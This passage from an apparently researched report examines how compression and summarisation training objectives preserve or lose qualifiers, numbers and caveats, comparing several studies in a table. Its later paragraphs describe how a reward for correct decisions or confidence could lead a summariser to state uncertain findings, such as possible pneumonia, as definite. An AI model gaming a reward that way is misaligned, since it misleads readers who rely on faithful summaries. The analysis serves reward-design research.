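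Training the compressor helped considerably at similar output lengths. When asked to keep 30% of meeting transcripts, the trained compressor kept 32%, and the larger model answered 35% of questions correctly from the compressed text. The untrained compressor kept 24%, and the larger model answered 20% correctly. When asked for 50%, the untrained compressor kept 29%, but the larger model still answered only 22% correctly. The trained compressor's advantage over LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens without rewriting, was much smaller. LLMLingua-2 kept 27% of the text, and the larger model answered 33% correctly.

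Obeying a length limit can also reduce accuracy. When asked to keep 10% of the text of short maths problems, the trained compressor kept 13%, and the larger model solved 13% of the problems from the compressed text. The untrained compressor ignored the limit and kept 46% of the text, and the larger model solved 67% of the problems.

Zakazov and colleagues didn't score whether their compressor kept qualifiers, but it dropped some in one of their examples. In a meeting transcript, a manager reported that growth had missed its target and said "We believe this is due to increased competition." When the compressor cut the transcript to 36% of its original length, it wrote "due competition". At 55%, it wrote "due increased competition". Both versions dropped "We believe" and kept every percentage, but only the shorter one changed "about 200" clients to "200".

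Other compressors turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model can read in place of words. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) tested one called xRAG by asking a model to write out the original text from the vectors. The reconstructions usually had the right topic but lost details such as numbers, dates and names.

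More detailed training preserved more details from the source, but that didn't guarantee more faithful answers. Łajewska and colleagues trained xRAG first on single sentences and then on passages, with one vector for each sentence. With the same number of vectors, the share of names, numbers and similar details that survived rose from 13% to 50%, and the share for plain numbers from 9% to 50%. But on one set of questions that required combining several facts, a measure of how well the source supported the answers fell from 0.31 to 0.23.

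### Rewarding qualifiers directly

The table compares how well these experiments can answer the question about brevity and caveats.

| Training | Equal length? | Qualifiers scored separately? | Who or what judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, Roit and colleagues | No, 18% shorter | No, but they reviewed 60 changes by hand | People and models |
| Two measures, Ye and colleagues | Not controlled | No | Models |
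| Reconstruction, SumOne | Same penalty, but longer than the untrained model's | No | Models and automatic tests |
| Three rewards, MaxIM | Same limit | Partly, in one rating of preferences and constraints | Models and automatic tests |
| Marked errors, Huang and colleagues | Not controlled | No | Models |
| Compressor, Cmprsr | Roughly, after matching actual lengths | No | Automatic tests |
| Vectors, Łajewska and colleagues | Yes | No, only names, numbers and similar details | Models and automatic tests |

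Several other objectives come close to rewarding decisions or certainty. *RASPER* (2026) describes training a summariser of hospital notes on how well its summaries help predict what happens to patients. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) rewards a summary when it leads to the right decision about whether to remove online content. Its formula includes a term for faithfulness, but the researchers set that term's weight to zero because they found that the decision reward was enough when combined with a limit on how far the model could drift.

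The correct decision can differ from the one the source supports. If a note mentions possible pneumonia and the patient turns out to have it, a summary that states the diagnosis as definite could earn a higher reward than a faithful one. Rewarding confidence has a similar problem. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the reward was the probability of a correct prediction, summaries kept the decisive facts and disregarded subtler information. A better objective would target the decision flips that Lee and colleagues measured in company reports, by rewarding summaries that lead to the same decision as the full document.

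*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training models to hedge closed-book answers according to their own uncertainty, which wouldn't teach them to preserve the uncertainty in a source. Du and colleagues tested a prompt, rather than a training objective, that forbids turning uncertain statements into definite ones.

The measurements needed for a better reward already exist. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues checked, the summaries lost roughly 50 constraints, contradicting only three and omitting the rest. A reward based on the same check would have counted every loss, including the omissions, which a reward for precision would not have penalized.

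In the earlier illustration with a source of 200 facts, counting the caveat as three facts would raise its value to 3 ÷ 202, or about 0.015, and the model would gain by keeping it. But a reward for caveats alone could teach a model to hedge everything or to keep caveats after dropping the claims they qualify, so the score would still have to link each caveat to its claim.
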